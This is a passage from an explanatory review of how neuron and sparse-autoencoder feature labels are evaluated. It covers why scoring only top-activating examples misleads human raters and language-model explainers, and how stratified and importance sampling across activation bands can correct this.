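Suppose a neuron responds to fish scales. The images that activate it most strongly will usually show fish, and those that activate it least may show monkeys. If one of the two test images shows a monkey, the participant can reject it and choose correctly without thinking about scales. A correct answer is then weak evidence that the neuron's pattern is recognisable.

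Colin and colleagues ran three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. They analysed data from the 392 people who completed the study successfully. The task was much like that of Zimmermann and colleagues, but half the participants saw individual neurons and half saw dictionary elements. A dictionary element is a combination of neurons that serves a similar purpose to an autoencoder feature. The researchers found these elements using non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into a small number of parts that can only be added together.

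To prevent the shortcut, two of the experiments used contrasting images with the same kind of subject as the strongly activating ones. For the fish-scale neuron, these might be other pictures of fish that barely activated it. When there weren't enough images with the same label, the researchers used a broader category.

| Model | Contrasting images | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary elements |
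|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any subject | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

On ResNet-50, matching the subjects lowered accuracy for neurons by less than three points and didn't lower it for dictionary elements. This suggests that people had not relied heavily on the shortcut. But the researchers looked through the trials by hand and judged that the control had only partly worked, so people may still have gotten some answers right from subject matter alone.

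Dictionary elements did better than neurons in all three experiments, but this result applies to their strongest images. The strong reference images came from the 150 that activated each unit most, out of about 50,000. The snow neuron could get a perfect score in these experiments because images of dogs activate it less strongly. The researchers also built each dictionary from the 300 images that most activated one neuron, so they chose elements to suit that neuron's strongest activations. The experiments don't show whether a dictionary element keeps the same meaning at weaker activations.

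### One rater and the whole range

Bricken and colleagues did ask a person to judge weaker activations, in a much smaller study of a language model. Their group's earlier work, including that of Elhage and colleagues, had concentrated on top examples. Bricken and colleagues saw this as a weakness, so they divided each unit's activations into 11 equal-width intervals between zero and the maximum.

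One of the paper's authors rated the units without knowing which were features and which were neurons. For each unit, he formed a hypothesis from examples across all the intervals and from the tokens that the unit made the model more likely to predict. He then scored individual intervals against that hypothesis:

- up to 3 points for his confidence in the hypothesis
- up to 5 for how well the activating tokens in the examples fitted it
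- up to 3 for how well the tokens that the unit promoted fitted it
- up to 3 for how specific it was

A unit that promoted some tokens that didn't fit could regain one point if the size of its effect clearly differed between those tokens and the ones that fit. The maximum score was 14.

The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means that he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Higher intervals fitted the hypotheses better than lower ones, even though he had seen the whole range before forming each hypothesis. So the difference isn't just a result of naming features from their top examples.

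A single annotator's scores are most useful for comparisons, because he applied the same standards throughout. Differences in taste are unlikely to explain a gap between 0 and 12. It's much less clear whether another person would also have given the features 12, and agreement can't be measured with one rater. He had also helped write the scoring rules. Even without labels, someone who works with autoencoders every day might recognise a feature from how cleanly it fires.

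The sample is also small, covering about two and a half of the 11 possible intervals per unit. That is enough to compare strong and weak intervals on average, but not to show where a particular feature's label stops being accurate.

The median of 12 also gives every interval the same weight, although most activations are weak. The invented feature described earlier fires on 500 tokens of concept A and 9,500 others. If its maximum activation is 12, the lowest of 11 equal intervals would contain about 63% of its activations but would be only one of the 11 intervals rated. A feature could therefore score well in most intervals and still be hard to interpret on most of the tokens that activate it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that feature pages state the percentage of activations in each interval, which would make this visible.

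Consistent examples also don't prove that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues trained another autoencoder on a copy of the language model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", even in their weakest intervals. The annotator's scores for the shuffled model fell into two groups, one at zero and one higher but still below the scores for the real features. Features in the higher group lost points because their effects on the output made no sense. If he had scored only the examples, these features would have been much harder to distinguish from the real ones.

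### What a rating of the top leaves out

Using a crowd of paid raters avoids relying on one person, but most crowd studies also ask about the top examples. They show raters a neuron's strongest images and a label, and ask how well the two match. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only one aspect of a label's accuracy.

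It measures specificity only for the strongest activations, and it does not measure sensitivity. They call specificity "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires and count how many of the neuron's activations the label predicts.

Suppose a collection of 10,000 images has 2,000 pictures of animals, of which 120 show dogs, and ten of those dogs are poodles. A neuron has an activation of about 1 on 100 of the dog pictures, including all ten poodles, and 0 on every other image. Its activation is very slightly higher on the poodles than on the other dogs.

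| Label | Images that fit it | Fits among the top ten | Correlation with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 10 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Dog | 120 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Animal | 2,000 | 10 | 0.20 |

Someone who sees only the top ten pictures gives all three labels full marks. "Poodle" misses 90 weaker activations, while "animal" wrongly predicts that the neuron will fire on 1,900 other pictures. Both mistakes lower the correlation.

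That is why Oikarinen and colleagues chose correlation as their target. For each image, let a be the neuron's activation and c be 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Then

correlation = average over all images of ((a − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)) × ((c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c))

The correlation between a neuron's activation, a, and the presence of a concept, c, is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A computer can quickly record a for every image, but someone has to look at the images to find c. Checking one label for one neuron would cost about $600 with three raters for each of the 50,000 images.

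### Choosing which images to show

A small random sample is much cheaper, but usually misses rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of missing it. The researchers would then have nothing to compare the activations with.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which means choosing informative images more often and then correcting for it. They used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to predict which images show the concept. An image was more likely to be sampled when its activation and SigLIP's prediction were both far from average. If this made an image 20 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample, the answer about it counted a twentieth as much. The resulting estimate is still about right, even though the sample contains a far higher share of strong activations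 and likely matches than the full collection.

Raters were also wrong about 13% of the time in a trial with five neurons that had clear meanings, 300 images and nine raters per image. When a concept is rare, this error rate can produce far more false reports than correct ones. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard and raters are wrong 13% of the time whether or not an image shows one, they will correctly report about 44 lizards and wrongly report almost 6,500.

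The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with an initial estimate of how likely the concept was. If that estimate is 1% and two raters both say yes, the probability becomes

(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 31%

A majority vote would treat the image as a definite match. If SigLIP's initial estimate of the chance of a match were 50%, two yes votes would raise it to 98%. The researchers tried using the same 1% initial estimate for every image and using SigLIP's own estimates.

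In the 2025 study, importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer images, and Bayesian pooling with SigLIP's estimates cut the number of ratings by another factor of about five. The researchers checked 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 90 images per pair and two raters per image, for $720, and estimate that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000. In the 2026 version, *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and the same co-authors report smaller savings. They needed about 13 times fewer images and three times fewer ratings per image, which cut the total cost by a factor of about 40.

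Even a 40-fold reduction makes it practical to judge labels by more than their top examples. However, the method works best only if SigLIP can detect the concept reasonably well, and it may help less with concepts that are hard to put into words.

### Which labels did best

The 2025 study compared five ways of labelling neurons, using 100 from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. The workers saw 15 images at a time and ticked those that showed the concept. The table gives the average correlation across the two models.

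| Method | How it chooses a label | Same initial estimate for every image | SigLIP's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to activations across the whole range | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Compares activations with the judgements of CLIP, an image-text model | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| MAIA | A language model studies strong examples and can edit or generate images | 0.11 | 0.14 |
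| INVERT | Finds the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the strongest examples | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations probably did best because it was the only one of the five methods fitted to the full range of activations. They were somewhat surprised that the two methods built on language models did no better than simpler ones. One reason they suggest is that these two methods focus on strong examples and so produce labels that are too specific for weaker ones. Another is that their labels vary more in quality from neuron to neuron.

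The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of using the full range, because the methods differ in many other ways. INVERT chooses its label by how likely an image with the concept is to activate the neuron more than an image without it. This measure also depends on images throughout the range, yet INVERT did no better than the methods that concentrate on strong examples.

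An automated comparison in the same study also gave mixed results. Compositional Explanations, an older method that describes a neuron's highest activations with three concepts, scored 0.14 on ResNet-50. Its clustered successor, which covers the full range of activations, scored 0.15 with 15 concepts and 0.10 with five. The researchers suspect that both methods did poorly because their list of concepts lacked some that were needed, such as animal species.

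Linear Explanations also won by a fairly small margin. With the same initial estimate for every image, it scored 0.178 on ResNet-50 against 0.158 for the runner-up, and each average had a standard error of more than 0.01. On the vision transformer, it scored 0.151 against 0.123, with even larger standard errors. Oikarinen and Weng developed the top two methods, but the workers only ticked images and had no obvious way to favour either one.

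All the scores are low in absolute terms. With a correlation of 0.2, an explanation accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rating errors probably explain some of this, but a single concept may also not be enough to describe a neuron with several meanings. In the automated comparison, a version of Linear Explanations that used the dataset's own class labels scored 0.18 on ResNet-50 with one concept per neuron and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts.

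More generally, Paulo and Belrose criticize this kind of score for mixing the quality of the label with how interpretable the unit is. A correlation of 0.1 could mean a bad label for a simple neuron or the best possible label for a messy one. This matters less when comparing methods on the same neurons, but a researcher can't tell from the score alone whether to write a better label or give up on the neuron.

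The ranking might also change with different raters or different units. Oikarinen and colleagues note that crowd workers aren't experts, so their ratings may favour simple labels over accurate ones that need specialist knowledge. They also think the two methods built on language models might do better on autoencoder features, where top examples may be a better guide, but they tested only neurons.

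## How language-model explainers are misled

A language model that sees only a feature's top examples is missing the same evidence as a human rater. A second language model usually tests the label the first one writes, but this test can give a wrong label a high score. Both the labeling and the testing date back to a 2023 OpenAI experiment.

### GPT-4 as explainer and scorer

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then used GPT-4 again to test the labels. For each neuron they followed three steps:

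1. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most.
2. GPT-4 read five top excerpts, with the neuron's activation given for each token, and wrote a short label.
3. Another copy of GPT-4 used the label to guess the activations in some excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated the correlation score described earlier.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that the correlation stood in for a more demanding test. In that test, the researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the guesses and measure how much GPT-2's output changes:

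score = 1 − (change in output with the guesses) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

A label scores 1 if the guesses leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute.

Most neurons fire so rarely that a test on a few random excerpts may include no strong activations, so the researchers also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix five top-activating excerpts with five random ones. They also wanted to know how well their method would work if someone solved the problem of polysemantic neurons, which may have no simple description. The top-and-random score therefore deliberately plays down a neuron's other meanings, which makes it a poor way to find out whether a neuron has any.

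Most of the labels scored badly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average of 0.15. It also reports that scores were highest with five top examples, changed little when more were added, and fell when weaker activations were included.

This result is partly circular if the test excerpts also come from the top of the range, so it may not be a good reason to show explainers only the top examples. In such a test, weaker examples teach the explainer about activations that hardly affect the score, and they may make its label vaguer for the activations that do.

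### The same evidence leads to the same mistake

Suppose GPT-4 explains Oikarinen and Weng's snow-and-dogs neuron from its top five examples. All five show snow, so GPT-4 writes "snow". A more capable model would write the same thing, because the examples give no evidence that the neuron also responds to dogs.

The instructions can also encourage a single answer. van der Ben and colleagues told their explainer to write one or two sentences and to "focus on the common pattern across all examples". That is sensible advice if the feature has one meaning. If two of ten examples don't fit the others, it encourages the explainer to ignore them or to find a broader phrase that covers everything. (The instructions did also tell it to admit when the pattern was unclear.)

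When a person and a language model agree on a label, it's tempting to treat this as confirmation. But two readers of the same 20 examples are a bit like two people who have read the same newspaper article. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of features keep one meaning across their activation range and 40% have a second meaning lower down. The top examples look equally clear in both groups, so the two readers agree 95% of the time in each. The chance that an agreed label holds across the range is then

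(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 60%

Their agreement leaves the probability unchanged. If the second reader had instead seen randomly chosen activations, the two might agree on only 20% of the features with a hidden second meaning. Agreement would then raise the probability to 88%.

Bills and colleagues checked that people preferred the labels that scored well. This check helps rule out labels that predict activations in ways people can't follow, but people who saw mostly strong activations would also prefer the label "snow" for the snow-and-dogs neuron.

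Two language models can agree because they saw the same examples. Van der Ben and colleagues gave Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini the same ten strongest passages for each feature of an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M. Their labels had average correlation scores of 0.740 and 0.753. This suggests that the choice between these two explainers hardly affects the average score, but it doesn't show that either one's labels fit the weaker activations.

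OpenAI reports that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its own label, then revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. This new evidence should work well for correcting labels that are too broad. For example, the research group EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explainer that had labeled it "the word stop" could easily test "the bus stop" and find that the feature doesn't fire. The method may help less when the label leaves out something the feature responds to, since an explainer that had written "snow" would have no particular reason to test a dog.

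### How a label for 5% of activations passes

In the invented mixture from earlier, concept A accounts for only 500 of a feature's 10,000 activations, but nearly always fills the top 20. An explainer would name the feature "A". Suppose the scorer applies this label perfectly, guessing one value on every token of A and zero everywhere else. The correlation over the 10,000 activating tokens is then

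√(p(1 − p)) × (mean activation on A − mean activation on other text) / standard deviation of all activations

- p is the share of the tokens that belong to A, which is 0.05.
- The two means are 8 and 1, so they differ by 7.
- The standard deviation of all 10,000 activations is about 1.84.

This gives 0.218 × 7 / 1.84, or about 0.83, so a label that is wrong for 95% of the activations would score among the best labels for GPT-2.

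The result depends on which tokens the test includes. For the third row below, assume that each of the five top excerpts contains one very strong activation on A, and that the feature fires on 1% of the remaining tokens, none of which are A.

| Tokens in the test | Correlation for the label "A" |
|---|---|
| The 10,000 tokens that activate the feature | 0.83 |
| A million tokens, of which 99% don't activate it | 0.78 |
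| Five top and five random excerpts of 64 tokens | 0.99 |
| Only activations below 4, which are 93% of the total | 0.04 |

The top-and-random excerpts would contain about six weak activations on other text. These are evidence against the label, but they hardly affect the score because the correlation depends on squared differences, which give strong activations far more weight. In the full mixture, the 500 tokens of A supply 64% of the sum of squared activations but only 30% of the plain sum, so the label looks much better on correlation than on the activation-weighted specificity described earlier.

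Among the weak activations, the label is almost useless, so the calculation supports Bricken and colleagues' objection to mixing top and random text.

Correlation is a reasonable measure in general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested how measures respond when a correct label is removed from some inputs where it belongs or added to random inputs where it doesn't. The correlation score fell in more than 99% of cases, as it should. In the mixture, a label that covered only half of A would score 0.58 instead of 0.83 on the activating tokens. The score is sensitive to a label missing 250 strong activations, but much less sensitive to one missing 9,500 weak ones.

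Yes-or-no tests can fail in a similar way. If the activating passages come from the top of the activation range, a scorer with the label "A" will accept all of them and reject random passages, for a perfect score. If they are a random sample of all the activations, the scorer will accept 5% of them and get 0.525, barely better than guessing.

Tying the scale to the strongest activation causes another problem. Zhang and Wang point out that a single outlier can put most of a feature's activations in the same band. If the activation is 100 on one token and below 10 on all the others, a ten-band scale puts the rest in the lowest band. In their test on 80 artificial features, described earlier, scoring by predicted strength gave the correct description the higher score for 67. That is worse than their ranking test but much better than the yes-or-no tests.

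Generating new text doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, in which a language model summarises the phrases that activate a unit most. The model then writes new text to match the summary, and the summary's score is how much more strongly the unit responds to this text than to unrelated text. The label "snow" would score well for a text version of the snow-and-dogs neuron, because text about snow activates it strongly and unrelated text rarely mentions dogs. SASC recovered 88% of the known meanings of a set of artificial units, but the researchers built each unit around a single description, so the test didn't show whether SASC would miss a second meaning.

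### Testing GPT-4's best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether the best-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL neurons were accurate. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they tested whether the neuron activates on text that fits the label and whether the text that activates the neuron fits the label.

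To test whether the neuron fired when the concept was present, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence with each. To test the reverse, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

The neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and 50% of the text that activated them fitted those labels. These figures are the sensitivity and specificity defined earlier, which Huang and colleagues call precision and recall. When they paired the labels with random neurons, the score combining the two fell from 0.56 to zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain information about the neurons.

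The test counted any activation above zero, so the specificity of 50% is close to what one would expect if top examples don't show a feature's other meanings. Specificity may be even lower in ordinary text, since GPT-3.5 wrote some of the test's activating sentences to fit the label. But the figure combines weak and strong activations, so some mismatches could come from a second meaning that GPT-4 would have seen if it had read more of the top examples.

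The sensitivity of 64% mostly points to a different problem, which is that some labels are too broad. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One labelled as responding to colour words fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Weaker examples wouldn't necessarily have corrected these labels. GPT-4 would have needed to see examples where the neuron didn't fire, such as sentences about Thursday.

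Huang and colleagues also explain how such labels get high scores. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so only the five random ones can reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. The label will nearly always get a perfect score although half of it is wrong. In the mixture, by contrast, the random excerpts do contain some evidence against the label, but it barely affects the correlation.

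Among the 300 labels, those with higher GPT-4 scores were no more accurate in the new test (a correlation of −0.1). All of them had scores between 0.8 and 1, so a strong correlation was unlikely. But the score would not have helped someone choose among these top-scoring labels.

Some labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the labels for GPT-2 XL contained the phrase "related to". In the similarly worded label "mentions of pizza and related food items", it isn't clear whether the related items are all Italian food, pizza toppings or both. An explainer that had seen the whole activation range could write labels just as vague.

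### Changing the neurons

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels could locate neurons that the model uses. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts whose answers depend on one concept, such as the name of a country followed by a request for its capital. They replaced some neurons' activations with those from another prompt, such as one that names a different country. If these neurons encode the country, the model should switch to the other country's capital.

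For each concept, researchers ranked the neurons by how confident GPT-4 was in giving them a label that matched it, then changed the top few per cent. On most tasks, this worked about as well as changing random neurons, though labels about numbers did somewhat better.

The researchers got much better results by choosing neurons that were highly active on the relevant tokens and not on others. In the model's first layer, the best 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. So the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but GPT-4's labels did not identify them. The comparison slightly favors the simpler method, since it used activations on the test prompts.

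It's hard to say how much sampling only the strongest examples contributed to this failure. A bad label will lead researchers to select the wrong neurons, but a neuron can also respond reliably to countries without affecting the model's answer. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, and suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit to study.

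### Good labels for untrained networks

A high score also doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the main test, Llama judged whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. The score is the chance that a correctly highlighted example ranks above an incorrectly highlighted one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

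In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In small models, the random networks scored lower, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer model. In a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

The control suggests why the random networks did well. A network with random weights still starts from the same vector every time it reads the word "file". An autoencoder can learn a feature for that vector, and a language model can correctly label the feature "the word file". Heap and colleagues found that the features of random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained networks, but not in those of random ones.

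The labels here are probably accurate, so top-only sampling isn't the likely cause. Bricken and colleagues found that single-token features in their shuffled model fired on the same token even when barely active, so examples from the whole activation range would support the same labels. In the experiment with random directions in BERT, by contrast, the top sentences shared a theme that often gave little information about the direction itself.

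Bills and colleagues had already produced high-scoring directions. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills's team started with random directions in one layer, labelled them, and repeatedly adjusted each direction so that its activations matched the guesses from its label. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons in that layer. These directions may well have clearer meanings than neurons, but the procedure optimized them for a test that tends to overlook weak activations, so the score can't show whether their meanings hold for those activations.

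### Repeating the same test

Some labels pass or fail mainly because of which passages are in the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this by changing one part of the labeling and scoring procedure at a time. For each feature, they randomly drew ten passages from the 100 that activated it most, wrote a label and scored it. They repeated this five times. In other experiments, they changed the corpus, the explainer or only the wording of the label.

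They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its own score when the researchers repeat the test, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Correlation score | Yes-or-no test on passages |
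|---|---|---|
| The draw of strong passages | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| The corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Scores were fairly consistent when only the explainer or the wording changed, but very inconsistent when the test passages changed. One feature received nearly identical labels in all five draws, but its correlation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its score on the yes-or-no test was 0.65 every time.

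The correlation score varied between the five draws even when averaged across more than 200 features. The averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If luck affected each feature independently, it would mostly cancel out, and the averages should differ by only a few hundredths. Something probably affected all the features in a draw together, such as a shared set of test passages. The paper's main text gives the draw's share of the variance as 59%, the figure mentioned earlier, but its detailed breakdown gives 50%.

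The instability has a different cause from the hidden meanings at weaker activations. All five draws came from the same pool of strong passages, and the labels were usually similar, but the scores changed. A label could be stable over a hundred draws from the top of the activation range and still miss everything below it.

For some features, the pool probably included more than strong activations. The corpus had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, and only 143 of the 258 active Pythia features activated on at least ten of them. For the other 115, the "top" examples were all the passages that activated them, and a pool of 100 would have to include passages that didn't activate the feature. This could explain some of the noise, and the study therefore isn't a clean test of labels from top examples.

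The corpus effect is closer to the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, because a new corpus supplies new top examples. But a new corpus changes both the label and the test passages, so either could cause the low consistency. Some features may also respond only to one kind of text, such as code. Still, the scores were inconsistent even between the Pile and C4, both broad collections with a lot of web text.

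The highlighted-token test, which Heap and colleagues relied on, was unreliable in a different way. Rewording a label without changing its meaning shifted the scores, with a consistency of only 0.24. A noisy test could make trained and random networks look more alike than they are. Noise probably doesn't explain all of Heap and colleagues' result, because they got similar results with the yes-or-no test on whole passages. The highlighted-token test also separated both kinds of network from the control.

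This noise makes it harder to tell whether a different choice of examples produces better labels. Paulo and colleagues aim for labels that hold across a broader set of activating contexts, and comparing these with labels from the top examples requires a score. If the average score can move from 0.08 to 0.52 between draws, a difference of 0.1 between two ways of choosing examples means little unless the researchers score both on the same passages and repeat the comparison several times.

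## Sampling across the activation range

To learn what a feature does at weaker activations, researchers have to include weaker examples both when they write the label and when they test it. Repeating a test can help with noisy scores, but it doesn't help if every example comes from the top of the range. Researchers usually include weaker examples through stratified sampling, which takes a set number of examples from each of several activation bands. The results depend heavily on how they draw the bands.

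### The procedure

1. Run a large and varied body of text through the model and record the feature's non-zero activations, with the text around each one.
2. Remove near-identical passages.
3. Divide the activations into bands by strength.
4. Draw the same number of examples at random from each band.
5. Show them to the explainer, along with the activation of each highlighted token, and ask for a description.
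6. Test the description on new examples from every band, mixed with passages that don't activate the feature.

The corpus has to be large because many features rarely fire. Paulo and colleagues ran their 10 million tokens through the model Gemma 2 9B and autoencoders with 131,000 features per layer. Of these features, 30% fired 200 times or fewer, and 15% never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training text, the shares fell to 15% and 1%. If a feature's 200 activations are split into ten equal groups, each group has only 20 to supply both the explainer's examples and the test passages.

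Storing every activation of every feature takes a lot of space, so researchers often keep a sample. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, keep up to 384 randomly chosen examples per feature. A random sample works for quantile sampling, where each band holds the same number of activations, but not for interval sampling, where each band has the same width. If only 46 of a feature's 10,000 activations are in the top two of ten equal-width intervals, a random sample of 384 will include about two of them. Researchers who want equal-width intervals have to keep a separate sample for each interval, or go through the corpus again once they know the feature's maximum activation.

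Removing exact copies doesn't guarantee varied examples. Kurochkin and colleagues extracted a window of 15 tokens on each side of an activation. Two windows can overlap without being identical, so a feature that fires throughout an article can supply several examples from it. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by taking only ten tokens from each context when they built the displays their examples came from.

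The explainer needs the activation strengths to tell which examples are strong. Paulo and colleagues print them after each passage. In one demonstration, the feature fires on "over the moon", and the prompt lists activations of 5, 6 and 9 for the three words. However, it isn't clear how much explainers use these numbers. EleutherAI tried adding activation strengths, instructions to reason step by step, and lists of the tokens that the feature makes more likely, but the extra information did not improve scores significantly.

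### What each rule shows the explainer

The invented mixture from earlier shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose concept A is skiing. The feature fires on 500 skiing tokens, with an average activation of 8, and on 9,500 tokens of assorted text, with an average of 1. In a typical corpus of this size, the strongest activation is about 12.5. The table shows what an explainer would see in 20 examples.

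| How the 20 examples are chosen | Average number about skiing | Chance that none are | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 20 | almost 0 | "Skiing" |
| Two from each of ten equal-width intervals | 11 | almost 0 | "Skiing, and weakly on assorted text" |
| At random, in proportion to activation | 6 | 0.1% | "Various topics, often skiing" |
| Two from each of ten equal-sized groups | 1 | 25% | "Assorted text" |
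| At random | 1 | 36% | "Assorted text" |

Quantile sampling can hide the skiing examples almost as thoroughly as showing only the top 20 hides everything else. All 500 skiing tokens are among the 1,000 strongest activations, so they make up half of the top group. But that is one group of ten, and it supplies only two of the 20 examples. If one of those two is about skiing, the explainer will probably treat it as an exception. The label "assorted text" fits 95% of the activations, but someone who relied on it to steer the model wouldn't know that the feature produces text about skiing.

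Sampling from intervals 1.25 wide shows both parts of the mixture. Examples above 6.25 are nearly always about skiing, about half of those from 5 to 6.25 are, and those below 3.75 almost never are. An explainer that sees the activation strengths could work out that "skiing" fits above roughly half the maximum and not below. Without the strengths, 11 skiing passages out of 20 would suggest that skiing accounts for more than half of the feature's activations, when the real share is 5%.

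The outlier problem that Zhang and Wang describe affects equal-width intervals too, since one extreme activation can push almost all the others into the lowest interval. One solution is to end the scale at the 99.9th percentile and put anything stronger in the top interval. Quantile sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the activations.

When researchers sample in proportion to activation, a token with an activation of 8 is eight times as likely to appear as one with an activation of 1. Skiing supplies about 30% of the mixture's total activation, and so about 30% of the examples. This rule makes most sense if an activation's effect on the model's output is proportional to its size, because each example then represents an equal share of the feature's total effect.

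### Recovering the real share

Interval sampling gives a distorted picture of how common each concept is, but a researcher can correct it afterwards. Let W_h be the share of all the feature's activations that are in band h, and let p_h be the share of the examples from that band that show the concept. The concept's share of all the activations is then

p = Σ W_h·p_h

A program can find each W_h by counting activations, so nobody has to read any extra passages. Suppose the 20 examples from the mixture include 11 about skiing, distributed like this:

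| Activation | Share of all activations | Examples about skiing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 (four intervals) | 94.5% | 0 of 8 |
| 5 to 6.25 (one interval) | 1.0% | 1 of 2 |
| 6.25 to 12.5 (five intervals) | 4.6% | 10 of 10 |

The estimate is 0.945 × 0 + 0.010 × 0.5 + 0.046 × 1, or about 5%, which is correct. The raw count of 11 out of 20 would have given 55%.

The same examples can also estimate the activation-weighted specificity discussed earlier. If a_h is the average activation in band h, the formula becomes

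activation-weighted share = Σ W_h·a_h·p_h / Σ W_h·a_h

For these 20 examples it gives about 30%, which is also correct.

In this mixture, the corrected estimate is usually within about 0.6 percentage points of the true share. With 20 random examples, the typical error would be almost five points. Interval sampling is more accurate here because skiing is concentrated in intervals that contain few activations, so an error in any one of them barely changes the total.

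The method works much less well for a concept that is spread thinly through the weak activations. The lowest interval contains 68% of the mixture's activations, but only two examples represent it. If a tenth of that interval were about cookery, both examples would miss it 81% of the time. If one of them were about cookery, the formula would estimate that cookery accounted for at least 34% of the feature's activations. A researcher who cares about weak activations should therefore draw more examples from the lowest bands and reweight them in the same way. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same kind of correction when they chose images for crowd workers.

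Reweighting cannot make the 20 strongest examples represent the full activation range, because it requires at least one example from every band that matters, and these examples all come from the top of the range.

### Automated scoring across intervals

Bricken and colleagues used equal-width intervals for an automated test as well as for their human rater. Claude 2 wrote a label for each feature from 49 examples. Ten came from the top interval, two from each of 12 other intervals, and five from random text. The remaining ten showed the feature's top tokens in different contexts. For example, if a feature fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, these passages contain "the" in other kinds of writing. They help Claude 2 avoid a label that is too broad, which weaker activations alone might not do.

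In a new conversation, Claude received the label and 60 fresh examples:

- six from the top interval
- two from each of the 12 other intervals
- ten from random text
- 20 with the top tokens in different contexts

Each example was nine tokens long, and Claude predicted an activation from 0 to 9 for every token, for a total of 540 predictions per feature. The score was the rank correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so a very strong activation can't dominate the score because of its size. Here, though, ordinary correlation gave almost the same results. Claude predicted features much better than neurons by either measure, in agreement with the human rater.

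These 60 examples are very different from ordinary text. Half of them come from the feature's activation intervals, although a typical feature fires on fewer than one token in a thousand. Bricken and colleagues therefore tried weighting the examples by how often they would occur in the corpus. Tokens from random text had a weight of 1, and tokens from an interval had a weight of

weight = (share of all tokens that activate the feature) × (share of its activations in that interval)

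The second factor is W_h again. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000 and 5% of its activations fall in an interval, examples from that interval have a weight of 0.00005. The passages with top tokens in different contexts had the same weight as the top interval.

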